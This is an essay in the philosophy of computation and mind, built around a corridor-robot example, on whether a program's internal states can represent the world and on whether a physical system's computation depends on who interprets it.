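# Do computational agents share an ontology with the world they represent?

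## What does it mean for a program to share an ontology with its world?

A computational agent is a program, or a machine controlled by one, that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Many such agents hold an internal model, which engineers describe by what it represents, such as a vacuum robot's map of a flat or a trading program's model of the market. Yet everything the program reads or changes is inside the computer. Even the map of a flat with sofas in it is a pattern of stored numbers. Philosophers of mind, philosophers of computation and theorists of artificial agents have all asked what connects the map to the flat, and whether the things in the model are the things in the flat. They all use the word "ontology", but in different senses.

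In philosophy, ontology is the study of what exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Ontology* gives it two main tasks, establishing what there is and describing the most general features and relations of what there is. By extension, the ontology of the world is the kinds, properties and relations that exist. The entry distinguishes this from ontological commitment, which is what would have to exist for a given set of beliefs to be true. Someone who believes that there is a number between 6 and 8 seems committed to numbers, but holding that belief does not make numbers exist.

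Computer scientists use "ontology" for something closer to a commitment. Gruber (2009), in *Ontology*, defines an ontology as a set of basic terms for modelling a domain, typically classes, attributes and relationships. People design it for a purpose, and the domain may be imaginary. Some of what a data model contains need not correspond to anything in the domain. Gruber's example is the identifier a database assigns to each individual, which is a by-product of the modelling. Theorists of agents have adopted this usage. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, treats "model" and "ontology" as synonyms, so an agent's ontology consists of the states and entities its model allows for. Asking whether an agent shares an ontology with its world therefore means comparing an ontology in the agent theorist's sense with one in the philosopher's.

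### A robot in a corridor

A very small agent will serve for making the comparison. A robot stands in a corridor of four cells. It has two commands, "move left" and "move right", and if it is already at an end, a move towards that end leaves it where it is. Its sensor gives one of three reports: "left end", "right end" or "neither". (The corridor is de Blanc's.) The robot's program keeps a position register of two bits and updates it after every command according to this table:

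| Register now | After "move left" | After "move right" | Report that fits the current value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 01 | left end |
| 01 | 00 | 10 | neither |
| 10 | 01 | 11 | neither |
| 11 | 10 | 11 | right end |

The program also corrects the count whenever the sensor reports an end, by setting the register to 00 or 11 to match. The sensor's report is the same in both middle cells, so only the record of past moves determines whether the register holds 01 or 10.

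This is an agent by the usual definition. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, a textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, defines an agent as a coupling of perception, reasoning and acting, situated in an environment. The definition covers both a thermostat and a whole society. Under it, something can affect what an agent does only by affecting one of the agent's inputs. These inputs include what the designers built in, what the agent has stored from the past, and the latest percept, which is one unit of input from the environment.

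The table also defines a computation, which is a change of state according to rules. The best-known formal account is Alan Turing's, whose machines manipulate discrete symbols on a tape by following a finite list of instructions. Such a machine is a mathematical object, and so is the table; neither has a weight or a temperature. A physical device implements the computation when its physical changes match those the rules prescribe. In the schema given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, the rules take state s1 to state s2, the device passes from physical state p1 to physical state p2, and an account of implementation has to specify what must hold for the physical change to count as the computational one. This requires at least a mapping between the physical and computational states. In the robot's register the mapping is many-to-one, because a range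 of slightly different voltages counts as the same bit.

### What the register value 11 is about

Suppose the register holds 11. We can describe this as two circuits at high voltage, as the number three, or as the robot being in the right-hand cell. All three descriptions may be apt at once, but the first describes the register's physical state, the second the number it encodes, and the third what it represents about the world.

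A representation is a state that stands for something else and can do so correctly or incorrectly. In *Mental Representation*, Martínez (2025) uses "content" for what a representation stands for and "vehicle" for the part of the system that carries, or might carry, content. The high voltages belong to the vehicle, and the right-hand cell is a candidate for the content. The number three is harder to classify. It describes the role of 11 in the table, where "move right" adds one and "move left" subtracts one, but the same table could run a lift in a building with four floors, so the arithmetic doesn't establish that the table is about a corridor.

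The possibility of error helps to tell the candidates apart. Suppose the robot starts at the left end with the register at 00 and moves right once, into the second cell, which changes the register to 01. At the next "move right" its wheels spin on some dust, so the robot stays put while the register goes to 10. The sensor reports "neither", just as it would if the move had worked. The third "move right" succeeds, leaving the robot in the third cell and the register at 11. The voltages are the ones that 11 requires, and two plus one is still three. The register contains a mistake only if 11 is about the robot's place in the corridor. Such mistakes are ordinary, because an agent controls only the message it sends to its motors, as Poole and Mackworth stress in their textbook, and its sensors may fail to reflect what is true.

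The slip leaves open whether 11 represents the robot's position or the sensor's output. If 11 means "the sensor is reporting the right end", the register is still wrong after the slip, because the sensor reports "neither". The two interpretations differ when the sensor breaks and reports "right end" while the robot is in the third cell. The program then sets the register to 11, which is correct about the sensor but incorrect about the robot's position. Philosophers call the sensor reading the proximal candidate and the cell the distal one. Martínez lists the possibility of distal contents among the widely agreed constraints on a theory of representation. Neuroscientists, for example, want to say that activity in a visual area of the brain represents the colour of a taxi, and not merely the activity of some earlier visual area.

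Another of these constraints is that representations can be of things that do not exist. A robot's three-bit register might hold the value 100, which stands for a fifth cell, when the corridor has only four. The robot's model would then allow for something the world lacks, which is the simplest way for the two ontologies to differ.

The robot's makers will say that 11 means the right-hand cell. Whether the register represents anything, and what it represents if it does, are separate questions, and the makers' word may or may not settle them. The rival answers are based on causes, internal structure or a state's function.

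### Composition, fit and agreement

Even with the contents fixed, "the robot shares an ontology with its world" can mean at least three things.

Sharing an ontology can mean that the agent consists of the same kinds of thing as its surroundings. A metal robot in a concrete corridor meets this condition, since both are ordinary matter under the same physical laws. Some theoretical agents don't meet it. One example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent, which considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. A computer could run any environment AIXI considers, but no computer could run AIXI itself. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) conclude that AIXI consists of a different and more powerful sort of stuff than its world.

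Someone else might mean that the agent's model fits the world, so that its categories match divisions in the world itself. The traditional image for this is carving nature at its joints, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* traces to Plato's *Phaedrus*. Philosophers call a grouping a natural kind when it reflects the structure of the world rather than human interests. In the examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), zinc is a natural grouping, whereas "culinary vegetables" and "cars manufactured in Germany" are sensible groupings whose boundaries come from people.

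Philosophers disagree about whether the world has natural divisions. Strong conventionalists deny that it has any, and regard a botanist's classes as no more privileged than a cook's. John Dupré, who calls his position promiscuous realism, thinks the world has a great many real divisions that cut across one another. Gardeners count calla lilies as lilies, botanists place them outside the genus *Lilium*, and Dupré thinks both classifications are legitimate. If he is right, two agents may have quite different models that both fit the world, whereas on the strong conventionalist view a model can fit only somebody's categories.

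That would leave only agreement, in which the agent's model divides the world the way its makers do. De Blanc observes that to specify a goal state by state, a programmer must understand the ontology that contains those states. This is usually not a problem when the programmer designed the ontology, but one the agent learned from experience may be opaque to the people who built the agent.

Fit and agreement both presuppose that an agent has a single model, but even a simple robot may have more than one. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in *Hierarchical Control*, describes a delivery robot with a layered control program. The top layer works through a list of named places, such as a storage room. The lower layers use only coordinates, so the top layer must translate each name into a pair of numbers before it passes the target down. A claim about this robot's ontology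 therefore has to specify the layer, since the program represents rooms in the top layer and points in the layers below.

### Each without the others

Composition, fit and agreement are independent, as the corridor robot can show. Suppose raised sills divide the corridor into four bays of equal length. The sills are hardly natural kinds, since builders put them there, but the robot's wheels bump over them whatever map anyone draws. That is enough to treat them as joints in this example.

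In the first case, a learning program has built a metal robot's model of a corridor from counts of wheel turns. The model divides the corridor into three equal stretches, and both boundaries fall inside bays, not on sills. The robot's makers divide the corridor into four cells. The robot has the same composition as its world, but its model matches neither the sills nor its makers' scheme.

The corridor could instead be in a video game, with the controller on a separate machine that exchanges only commands and reports with the game. Nothing in the game's corridor is a part of the controller. This learning program also receives a signal for each jolt, and it has found the four bays. Its makers care about deliveries, so they divide the corridor into a loading zone and a storage zone, with the boundary in the middle of the second bay. This case has fit, but neither agreement nor common composition.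 One might object that the game and the controller are both ultimately electrical states in chips. They are, so a claim of common composition has to specify a level of description. The game's corridor has walls and sills as parts, and the controller has no such parts. An uncomputable controller like AIXI would answer the objection more directly, but nobody could build one.

The makers' and the controller's categories can be identical and still be wrong about the corridor. This would happen if the game and the separate machine stayed the same, but the makers wrote the four-cell table by hand and a level designer later rebuilt the corridor with five equal bays without telling anyone. De Blanc's own example concerns the discovery that a corridor thought to have four cells has five, and how to translate the agent's goal from the old model to the new one.

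If engineers can easily read a program's model, that is evidence that the model agrees with their concepts, but it might not be evidence that the model fits the world. We also can't infer how a robot's model divides up a room from the fact that the robot is a physical object.

### Boxed, embedded and simulated agents

Every theory of agents has to choose where to put the agent, and composition bears on that choice. Demski and Garrabrant, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduce the options with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his mind, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in it. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change. She is smaller than it and made of the same pieces as the rest of it, and her choice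 of action is one more fact about it.

An agent like Alexei is a boxed agent, one that the theory models as separate from its environment and connected to it by fixed input and output channels. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic", and other writers call them "Cartesian". Emmy is an embedded agent, one that the theory models as part of its environment. According to Demski and Garrabrant, an embedded agent lacks well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and has parts similar to those of the environment. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* describes the difficulty for such an agent as that of mapping a territory that includes the map. The corridor robot faces a small version of this difficulty because its register is an object in the corridor, but the four-row table has a place only for the robot's position and none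 for the register.

A simulated agent is one whose body and surroundings are themselves run by a program. *Embedded and Simulated Agents*, in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes how this program takes in the agent's commands and returns suitable percepts. Engineers use such simulations to debug a controller before using it in an expensive body or at a dangerous site.

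In the same passage, Poole and Mackworth call an agent "embedded" when it runs in the real world, with real sensing and real action, rather than in a simulation. Demski and Garrabrant mean that the agent is part of what it has to model. The metal robot is embedded in the textbook's sense once it is running, but its four-row table still represents it as a boxed agent, with only a position, outgoing commands and incoming reports. It is less confusing to call the textbook's agent "physical" and keep "embedded" for Demski and Garrabrant's.

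In their usage, an agent can be both simulated and embedded. Suppose one program computes the corridor, the robot and the robot's register, all by the same rules, so that a block falling in the corridor could change a bit in the register. The robot would touch the physical world only through the computer that runs it, but it would still be embedded in its world, as Emmy is.

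## Can a process that works only on its own states be about anything outside them?

The corridor robot's program updates its register using a table that contains only bit patterns, commands and sensor reports, not the corridor itself. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the best-known account of how a program is confined to its own symbols. He rejected the further conclusion, which can seem to follow, that the symbols are about nothing outside the machine.

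### The formality condition

In *Methodological solipsism considered as a research strategy in cognitive psychology* (1980), Fodor separated two theories that psychologists tended to accept together. According to the representational theory of mind, to think that Marvin is melancholy is to stand in some relation to an inner representation with that content. The computational theory adds that mental processes are operations on such representations and have access only to the representations' form. Fodor called this restriction the formality condition.

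In the paper, which John Haugeland reprinted in his collection *Mind Design*, Fodor defines formal operations as those we can specify without mentioning truth, reference, meaning or any other semantic property. He admits that this is vague, since nobody has a complete list of semantic properties, and relies on the metaphor of a symbol's shape. Still, the idea is clear enough to apply to the corridor robot. The rule that changes 10 to 11 after "move right" applies because the register holds the pattern 10, even if the wheels have slipped.

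Fodor pictures the mind as a Turing machine with sense organs that write symbols on its tape, so the surroundings can affect the computation only through those symbols. The computation would run identically if Descartes's deceiving demon typed the symbols instead. It therefore has no access to whether its symbols are true, whether they refer to anything, or even whether they are representations of the environment. A psychologist who accepts the formality condition has to describe mental states without mentioning the things they are about. Fodor calls this methodological solipsism, a phrase he takes from Hilary Putnam. Unlike solipsism proper, which holds that nothing exists outside one's own mind, it only omits the outside world from the theory.

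Under this restriction, Fodor concludes, psychology can study belief but neither knowledge nor perception, because nobody can know what is false or see what isn't there. He accepts the loss because he thinks how an agent represents a thing explains what the agent does. Oedipus wants to marry Jocasta, who is his mother. He courts her when he thinks of her as Jocasta, and blinds himself when he comes to think of her as his mother. The woman is the same in both cases, so a theory that sorted his thoughts by what they refer to would miss the difference. And Fodor can't see how two representations could differ in their effects unless they differed in form.

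He also offers what he calls a sketch of a more general argument. Compare the rule "if P, do such and such" with the rule "if you believe that P, do such and such". When you believe P but P is false, you obey the first rule by holding back and the second by acting. Yet trying to obey one is no different from trying to obey the other, because once you have done your best to find out whether P is true, you have done all you can to obey either. Similarly, the corridor robot's makers can write "stop if the register holds 11", but they can't write an instruction that stops the robot only when 11 is correct. A better sensor would help, but only by giving the program one more internal state to check.

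### A program that dreams it is a robot

Fodor's main example is a program that Terry Winograd wrote around 1970. It converses in something close to English about a set of blocks that don't exist, simulates arranging them on request, reports their present and past positions, and makes simple plans. The programmer has set up the machine's memory as it would be if there were blocks to perceive and move, and their absence makes no difference to how the program runs. Fodor concludes that all the machine's beliefs are false, and that it is "a mere computer which dreams that it's a robot".

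This example is often read as showing that the program's states have no external content, but it can't show that if Fodor describes it correctly. A belief has to be about something before it can be false. If the program falsely believes that there is a red block on the table, one of its states represents a red block, in the way that the value 100 in a three-bit register could represent a fifth cell in a four-cell corridor. (Whether the state might refer to a simulated block instead is a problem about simulated worlds.)

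Fodor's next example is a machine that answers baseball questions and prints that the pitcher Robin Roberts won 28 games. Fodor denies that the machine has referred to Roberts, and says that any such interpretation belongs to the programmer. So he credits the earlier program with false beliefs but denies that this one refers to anything. Neither verdict follows from the formality condition, which restricts what a process can respond to but doesn't settle what its states are about.

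A program is no less formal when the blocks it moves are real. Rapaport (2015), in *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, recalls a live demonstration of a robot that stacked blocks. One block was out of place, and the robot picked it up and dropped it, while the program went on executing "perfectly". Like Winograd's program, it was insensitive to its mistake. But here we could check the program's record against a particular block, and the record was wrong.

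### What compiled code is about

Fodor had already attacked the idea that a program's own workings could supply meanings. "Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother" (1978) criticizes procedural semantics, the theory that the meaning of a sentence is a procedure for doing something with it. Johnson-Laird's "Procedural semantics" (1977) bases its version of the theory on an analogy with programming languages, under the slogan "compile and execute". A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions a machine can carry out. On this account, a listener similarly translates a sentence into an internal program and can then choose whether to run it.

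Fodor objects that compiling is only translation. Translating English into machine code no more explains what either is about than translating a French sentence into Finnish does. Read literally, the machine code is about the machine. Its instructions are to copy the number at one address into a register, compare it with another number and set a bit. Suppose a delivery robot compiles the question "Is the parcel in the storage room?" The resulting code, read literally, mentions addresses and registers but no parcel. If that code were the meaning of the question, the question would be about registers, which it isn't. If the code is about the parcel, something other than the compiler makes it so.

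In the same paper, Rapaport retells an example that Fodor got from Georges Rey. One program simulates the Six Day War and another simulates a game of chess, yet a machine running either would go through identical steps. The steps alone therefore don't determine whether a run is about the war or about chess. Rapaport adds a real case that comes close, a method for analysing X-ray diffraction data that also solves Sudoku puzzles after a few modifications.

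In *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science*, Dennett (1991) reports that Johnson-Laird accused Fodor of inventing a straw man, and he thinks Johnson-Laird defended the charge well. But the point about translation holds even if nobody believed the theory in the form Fodor attacked.

The literal reading of the code is more open to doubt. *The Philosophy of Computer Languages* (White 2002) explains another way that computer scientists read a program. In the 1960s Christopher Strachey, Peter Landin, Dana Scott and others began to assign a mathematical object to every piece of code, instead of describing what the machine does. On this approach, a subroutine that doubles its input stands for the doubling function, whichever registers it uses. So machine code can be read as being about registers or about numbers. Fodor's argument shows that compiling does not add a reading about parcels, but not that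 the reading about registers is the only correct one.

### Twin Earth

Putnam's "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975) argues that what goes on inside even a whole mind doesn't fix what its thoughts are about. This is the standard reply to defenders of internal meaning who say that these programs are too simple but a whole mind wouldn't be. Putnam imagines a planet, usually called Twin Earth, where everything is as it is here except that the liquid in the lakes and taps is a different chemical, XYZ, instead of H2O. In Fodor's retelling, every inhabitant of Greater Boston has a double there whose nervous system is the same down to the microparticles. The doubles even call their liquid "water". But when a Bostonian thinks that water is wet, the thought is about H2O, while the double's thought is about XYZ, although the same thing is going on in both heads.

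Putnam distinguishes narrow psychological states from wide ones. We can ascribe a narrow state to someone without presupposing that any other individual exists. Jealousy of a rival is wide because it requires the rival to exist. Philosophers apply the same distinction to content. Narrow content depends only on what is inside the head, so the Bostonian and the double share it. Wide content also depends on their surroundings and differs between them.

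Some people don't share Putnam's intuition and would say that XYZ is a second kind of water. Fodor allows that they may be right, but the general point doesn't depend on the water example. He observes that two people who each think "I'm ill" are thinking about different people, even if everything in their heads is the same, and one of them may be right while the other is wrong.

The corridor robot shows this without relying on intuitions about minds. Two copies of it start at the left ends of two identical corridors, and each receives the command "move right" twice. One robot's wheels slip on the second command. Both sensors read "neither" both times, and both registers end at 10. If 10 means that the robot carrying the register is in the third cell, one register is correct and the other is mistaken, even though the two programs' states are identical at every step.

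Putnam and Fodor draw opposite lessons from Twin Earth. Putnam thinks the restriction to narrow states is a prejudice, and cites three centuries of failure in the psychology that observed it. Fodor thinks the example shows how hopeless a science of wide states would be. To state a law connecting thoughts about salt with salt, a psychologist would need a scientific description of salt from chemistry. Thoughts can be about anything, so the psychologist would have to wait for every other science to finish. Though Fodor is pessimistic about this research programme, he has no doubt that he sometimes thinks about Robin Roberts, and he presumes that some causal relation between them makes this possible. For simple robots, even the pessimism about research seems excessive, since their makers can check a register's value against a tape measure without knowing any laws about corridors.

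### A room and a dictionary

In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), John Searle moves the argument from reference to understanding. He imagines himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in Chinese writing, which he can't read, and the rulebook tells him which characters to pass back, based only on the shapes of the characters he receives. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's. Searle still understands no Chinese, and he argues that a computer running the same rules as a program has nothing he lacks. He concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

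One objection to Searle's Chinese room argument, the robot reply, is that the room is cut off from the world. If the computer were put in a robot with a camera and arms, the reply goes, its symbols would be connected to the things they stand for. Searle answers that this concedes that symbol manipulation alone is not enough, because it adds a connection to the world. He then imagines himself inside the robot's head. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he passes out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and sees only more shapes.

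That answer is more convincing about understanding than about content. If a clerk relays coded readings from a flood gauge without knowing the code, the readings are still about the height of the river. Similarly, characters that reach Searle whenever a cat is in front of the camera might carry information about cats, even if he doesn't understand them. Rapaport goes further, drawing on a time when he followed an assistant's instructions to fill in the cells of a spreadsheet and found out only afterwards that he had been adding two numbers. He suggests that Searle in the room might likewise be understanding Chinese without knowing it. This is much harder to accept than the idea that someone can add without knowing it, and Searle's case depends on denying that anyone can understand without knowing it.

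Stevan Harnad's "The Symbol Grounding Problem" (1990) asks how a system's symbols could have meanings that don't depend on the people who use it. He imagines someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads only to other entries, so the learner never learns what any symbol means. A similar worry arises about programs trained only on text. Harnad proposes tying a basic set of symbols to nonsymbolic capacities. The system keeps analogue copies of its sensory input and learns to detect the features that distinguish members of a category from other things. Once it can pick out horses and stripes this way, it can define "zebra" as a horse with stripes and recognise the first zebra it meets.

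Harnad's proposal connects the symbols to the world, but a connection may not be enough to determine what they are about. For example, the corridor robot's register is connected to a sensor, yet it is still unclear whether 11 is about the right-hand cell or the sensor's report.

### The argument and its missing premise

Put together, these cases suggest a strong argument that programs are confined to their own symbols:

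1. A program's operations respond only to the form of its states.
2. The form of a state does not fix what the state refers to.
3. Therefore a program's states have no content about anything outside the program.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises, though both are plausible. The claim about operations is close to a definition of computing, at least as Fodor understands it, and the example of the two robots in their corridors supports the claim about reference. But if form doesn't fix what a state refers to, something else might, and the premises don't rule that out. The argument needs the further premise that a state can have only the content that its form fixes or that the operations on it respond to.

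The states a process works on may be about something outside them, even if the process responds only to the states themselves. A photocopier responds only to light and dark patches, but the letter it copies may be about somebody's grandmother. Fodor makes the same distinction in his 1980 paper, where he writes that to deny that mental operations have access to the semantic properties of representations is not to deny that the representations have such properties.

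The extra premise would also prove too much. A neuron in the visual system responds to chemicals at its synapses and to the voltage across its membrane. It has no more contact with a taxi than the robot's register has with the corridor, and an electrode that reproduced its normal input would make it fire in the same way. If responding only to local causes ruled out external content, nobody's brain would ever have represented a taxi. Someone could accept that result, but the argument would then lose the contrast between programs and people that made it interesting.

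Searle rejects the comparison between programs and brains because he believes that brains have causal powers that produce understanding, and that no program has these powers merely by being a program. Even if he is right, a program's operations are no more local than those of neurons. His argument would therefore depend entirely on what those powers are, and not on locality.

The weaker claim that internal operations alone do not determine content still holds. It is enough to show that nobody can work out what a program is about from its listing. But internal operations do narrow the possibilities. The corridor robot's table would suit a lift as well as a corridor, but not a circular track of four rooms, where moving right from the last room leads back to the first.

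Most philosophers who take mental representation seriously look outside the head for the rest of what gives a state its content. Egan, in *How to think about mental content*, describes a received view on which a state represents something only if some naturalistic relation holds between the two. Causal theories of content offer one candidate for this relation, and Fodor came to hold such a theory. Brook and Stainton (1997), in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, examine his attempt to combine the computational theory of mind with the view that content consists only of causal or lawlike relations between the brain and the world. So Fodor, who formulated the formality condition, believed that purely formal processes could operate on states with external content. Dennett, who ties content to function, finds the relation Fodor appeals to mysterious, but he too thinks that such states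 can have content.

### Can understanding be internal?

The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport believes that a system can do much more internally than Searle or Harnad allows. In *Semiotic Systems, Computers, and the Mind*, he calls his theory syntactic semantics. Semantics normally studies relations between symbols and what they stand for, and syntax studies relations among the symbols themselves. Rapaport argues that an agent has direct access only to internal representatives of external things, so a word and its meaning must both have representatives inside the agent. On his view, the relation between those representatives is a relation among internal symbols, so a computer can work on it by formal operations and thereby do semantics by doing syntax.

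Rapaport's example is a pink ice cube. Light from the cube enters a person's eye and eventually causes certain neurons to fire. Those firings represent pinkness and cubicness, though nothing in the brain is pink or cubic. Other firings make up the thought "That's a pink ice cube", and the brain associates the two sets. A computer with a camera could build representations of the cube and the sentence and link them in a single internal language. Rapaport sees no significant difference between the two cases.

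Rapaport also has an answer to the Chinese dictionary example. Understanding one thing in terms of another requires already understanding the other, so the chain must stop somewhere. For Rapaport, it stops when a system understands a set of symbols in terms of that same set, by getting used to how the symbols are related. The learner with the dictionary would only need to become familiar enough with these relations, without anything outside the symbols.

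This may explain how a system uses a word competently, but it doesn't explain reference. The Bostonian and the double have the same internal connections, including the one between the word "water" and the inner representative of the liquid, yet they refer to different liquids. Linking a word to an internal representative doesn't settle what the representative represents. Rapaport's own example also relies on more than internal links. He says that causal links connect the computer's representations to the real ice cube, and he is willing to limit his case to computers with sensors and some means of acting.

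He could reply that understanding never needed reference. Some words, such as "unicorn", have no external referent, and he proposes to treat all words alike, so that "horse" also has only an internal one. This works for "unicorn", but it makes ordinary mistakes hard to describe. If somebody moves a parcel after the delivery robot's program has recorded it as being in the storage room, the program's internal states may all still agree with one another, but the record is wrong because the parcel is somewhere else.

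The philosopher James Fetzer, to whom Rapaport is replying, raises a different objection. He grants that the shapes, sizes and positions of the marks inside a computer affect what it does, but argues that the marks don't mean anything to the computer. Rapaport answers that this is true of present machines at most, and that Fetzer would have to show that the marks could never mean anything to any computer. Until one of them can say what it takes for a mark to mean something to a machine, the marks may still mean something only to the people who read them.

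## Does a machine's computation depend on who interprets it?

Some philosophers think that the people who read a computer's marks supply the computation as well as the meaning. On this view, without those people the corridor robot would contain voltages that change according to physical laws, but no register, no value 11 and no table of rules. If so, it makes no sense to ask whether the robot's model divides the corridor as the world does, because the model exists only in an engineer's description.

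Whether they are right depends on what it takes for a physical thing to implement a computation. Implementation requires at least a mapping from physical to computational states. *Computation in Context* (2024) sets out the simplest answer, the simple mapping account, which accepts any mapping f under which the device's transitions mirror the program's. The account doesn't limit which physical states f can group together, and critics have used this freedom to argue that implementation is trivial.

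### Putnam's rock

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argues that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton (a machine with finitely many states and rules for moving between them). In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) goes through the argument in detail before replying to it.

Take a rock, and a program without inputs that alternates between two states, A and B. Light and gravity from the surroundings keep changing the rock slightly, so Putnam assumes that its total physical state, down to the last particle, never repeats. Let s1 be the collection of all the total states the rock passes through in the minute after 12:00, s2 the collection for the next minute, and so on. No total state belongs to two collections. Putnam's example lasts seven minutes, but four are enough:

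| Minute beginning | Rock is in | Program should be in |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s1 | A |
| 12:01 | s2 | B |
| 12:02 | s3 | A |
| 12:03 | s4 | B |

We can define a physical state a as "s1 or s3" and a physical state b as "s2 or s4", and let f map a to A and b to B. The rock then goes through a, b, a, b, as the program requires. We can do the same for any other program without inputs by writing down the states it would go through, matching them to successive minutes, and grouping the minutes that have the same program state.

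John Searle reaches a similar conclusion in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), where he says that, under a suitable interpretation, the wall behind him implements WordStar, an early word processor. He infers that computation exists only relative to an observer and is not intrinsic to physics. Putnam's target was functionalism, the view that to have a mind is to have the right organisation. In the computational version, this means running the right automaton. If the rock runs every automaton, it should have a mind. It should also have every model of every corridor, including models that contradict one another.

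### Counterfactuals and separate parts

Chalmers objects that the mapping covers only what the rock happened to do. To implement the program, the rock would have to go from a to b however it came to be in a. If a cloud had passed over at 12:01, the rock might have gone into some state outside s2. One could also object that "s1 or s3" isn't a natural physical state, but Chalmers doesn't rely on this, because he can't find an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would support this objection.

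The mapping also has to cover transitions that a particular run doesn't use. The corridor robot's table has eight transitions, one for each combination of four register values and two commands. If the robot moves right twice and then left, it uses three of them. If we match a rock to this run minute by minute, nothing in the rock corresponds to the other five.

Chalmers then repairs Putnam's argument to see how much of it holds. He supposes that the rock contains a clock and a dial. The clock is a part that runs through a sequence of states whatever happens around it, and the dial is a part that stays at whatever setting it is given. The clock makes the transitions reliable, and other dial settings provide states for the unused transitions. Chalmers proves that anything with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that has no inputs. He concludes that such automata have too little structure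 to describe a mind.

Inputs add structure, because one state can then lead to several others, but not enough to determine which computation a machine performs. Chalmers compares a machine that outputs 0 for every number with one that tests whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 anyway. If the first machine also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, it counts as implementing the second machine's computation.

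His solution is to use combinatorial state automata, in which each state is a list of components and the rules specify how each component's next value depends on the components' current values and the input. A physical system implements such an automaton only if each component corresponds to a separate physical region and the regions affect one another as the rules require. In the corridor robot's table, for example, the left-hand bit becomes 1 after "move right" if either bit was 1. The robot must therefore have a separate circuit for each bit, and if an engineer sets only the right-hand circuit high, the left-hand one must go high at the next "move right". Very few physical systems will meet hundreds of such conditions by accident.

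Chalmers admits that the account still allows spurious implementations if every component keeps a record of the whole previous state. With three components, such a system triples in size at each step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10^47 times its original size. No real system could grow like that, but he thinks it shouldn't count as an implementation even in principle, and he leaves open what further condition would exclude it. The demand for separate regions may also be too strict, since a computer with virtual memory moves the same value from place to place. Brown, a philosopher at Trinity University, suggests that finite combinatorial automata without inputs still have trivial implementations. His point doesn't apply to the robot, which has inputs.

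Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker version of Putnam's result. He argues that, over a limited period, any open system implements the trace of a program's run, which is the sequence of states the program goes through on one input. Chalmers had already granted something close to this, so they disagree about whether a trace is enough for a mind. A trace isn't enough for a model of a corridor, because a printed list of the register's past values also matches the run, but the list would be the same whatever command came next.

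### Does everything compute?

Even on Chalmers's account a rock computes something, since every physical system implements a trivial automaton with one state. This is a weak form of pancomputationalism, the view that everything computes. In *Pancomputationalism*, Müller (2014) distinguishes a realist tradition, in which the universe is fundamentally a computer, from an anti-realist one, in which anything is a computer if we choose to describe it that way. He places both Searle and Chalmers in the anti-realist tradition. That seems unfair to Chalmers, who lets observers choose which of a system's computations to discuss but thinks there is an objective fact about which ones the system implements.

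If realist pancomputationalism were true, agents and their worlds would both consist of computation. Müller argues that it can't be true as a reduction of physics. If physical processes were nothing more than computations, two processes that performed the same computation would be the same physical process. But electronic circuits and a clerk with a pencil can perform the same computation through different physical processes. He adds that the physical process doesn't determine the computation, because one process can perform two different computations.

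### One gate, two functions

Logic gates support Müller's last claim better than rocks do. Suppose a gate has two inputs, and its output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
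| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

If high means 1, the gate computes AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high means 0, it computes OR, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1. Both mappings cover every possible input and assign a separate wire to each component, so both satisfy Chalmers's conditions.

The corridor robot's register is ambiguous in the same way. If high is read as 1, each successful "move right" adds one, and the register counts the cells to the robot's left. If high is read as 0, each successful "move right" subtracts one, and the register counts the cells to the robot's right. The choice of labels changes the arithmetic, but the four voltage patterns correspond to the same four cells in the same order. For example, on either reading, both circuits are high when the register represents the robot as being in the right-hand cell.

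This suggests that the gate computes only one thing, which we can name in two ways. Some philosophers accept this and don't count the labels as part of the computation. In *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Oron Shagrir, a philosopher at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, describes a case that is harder to dismiss as a difference in names. It involves gates that respond differently to low, middle and high voltages. One gate, P, outputs a high voltage if both inputs are high, a low voltage if both are low, and a middle voltage otherwise. Another, S, outputs the lower of its two input levels.

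If only high counts as 1, both P and S compute AND. If middle and high both count as 1, S still computes AND but P computes OR. A chain of gates in the order S, P, S, P therefore performs four ANDs under the first grouping, and AND, OR, AND, OR under the second. Swapping the names 0 and 1 could turn four ANDs into four ORs, but not into an alternating series. The two groupings give the chain different computational structures, and each meets Chalmers's conditions.

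Shagrir acknowledges that a fuller description of the chain, with three values, entails both two-valued descriptions. He thinks it would be ad hoc to say that only the fullest description matters for having a mind. Saying this about a program's ontology seems less ad hoc, because the fuller description includes distinctions that the coarser ones leave out. If P were in a robot's controller and the middle voltage made the wheels turn slowly, a two-valued description would omit a difference that affects where the robot goes.

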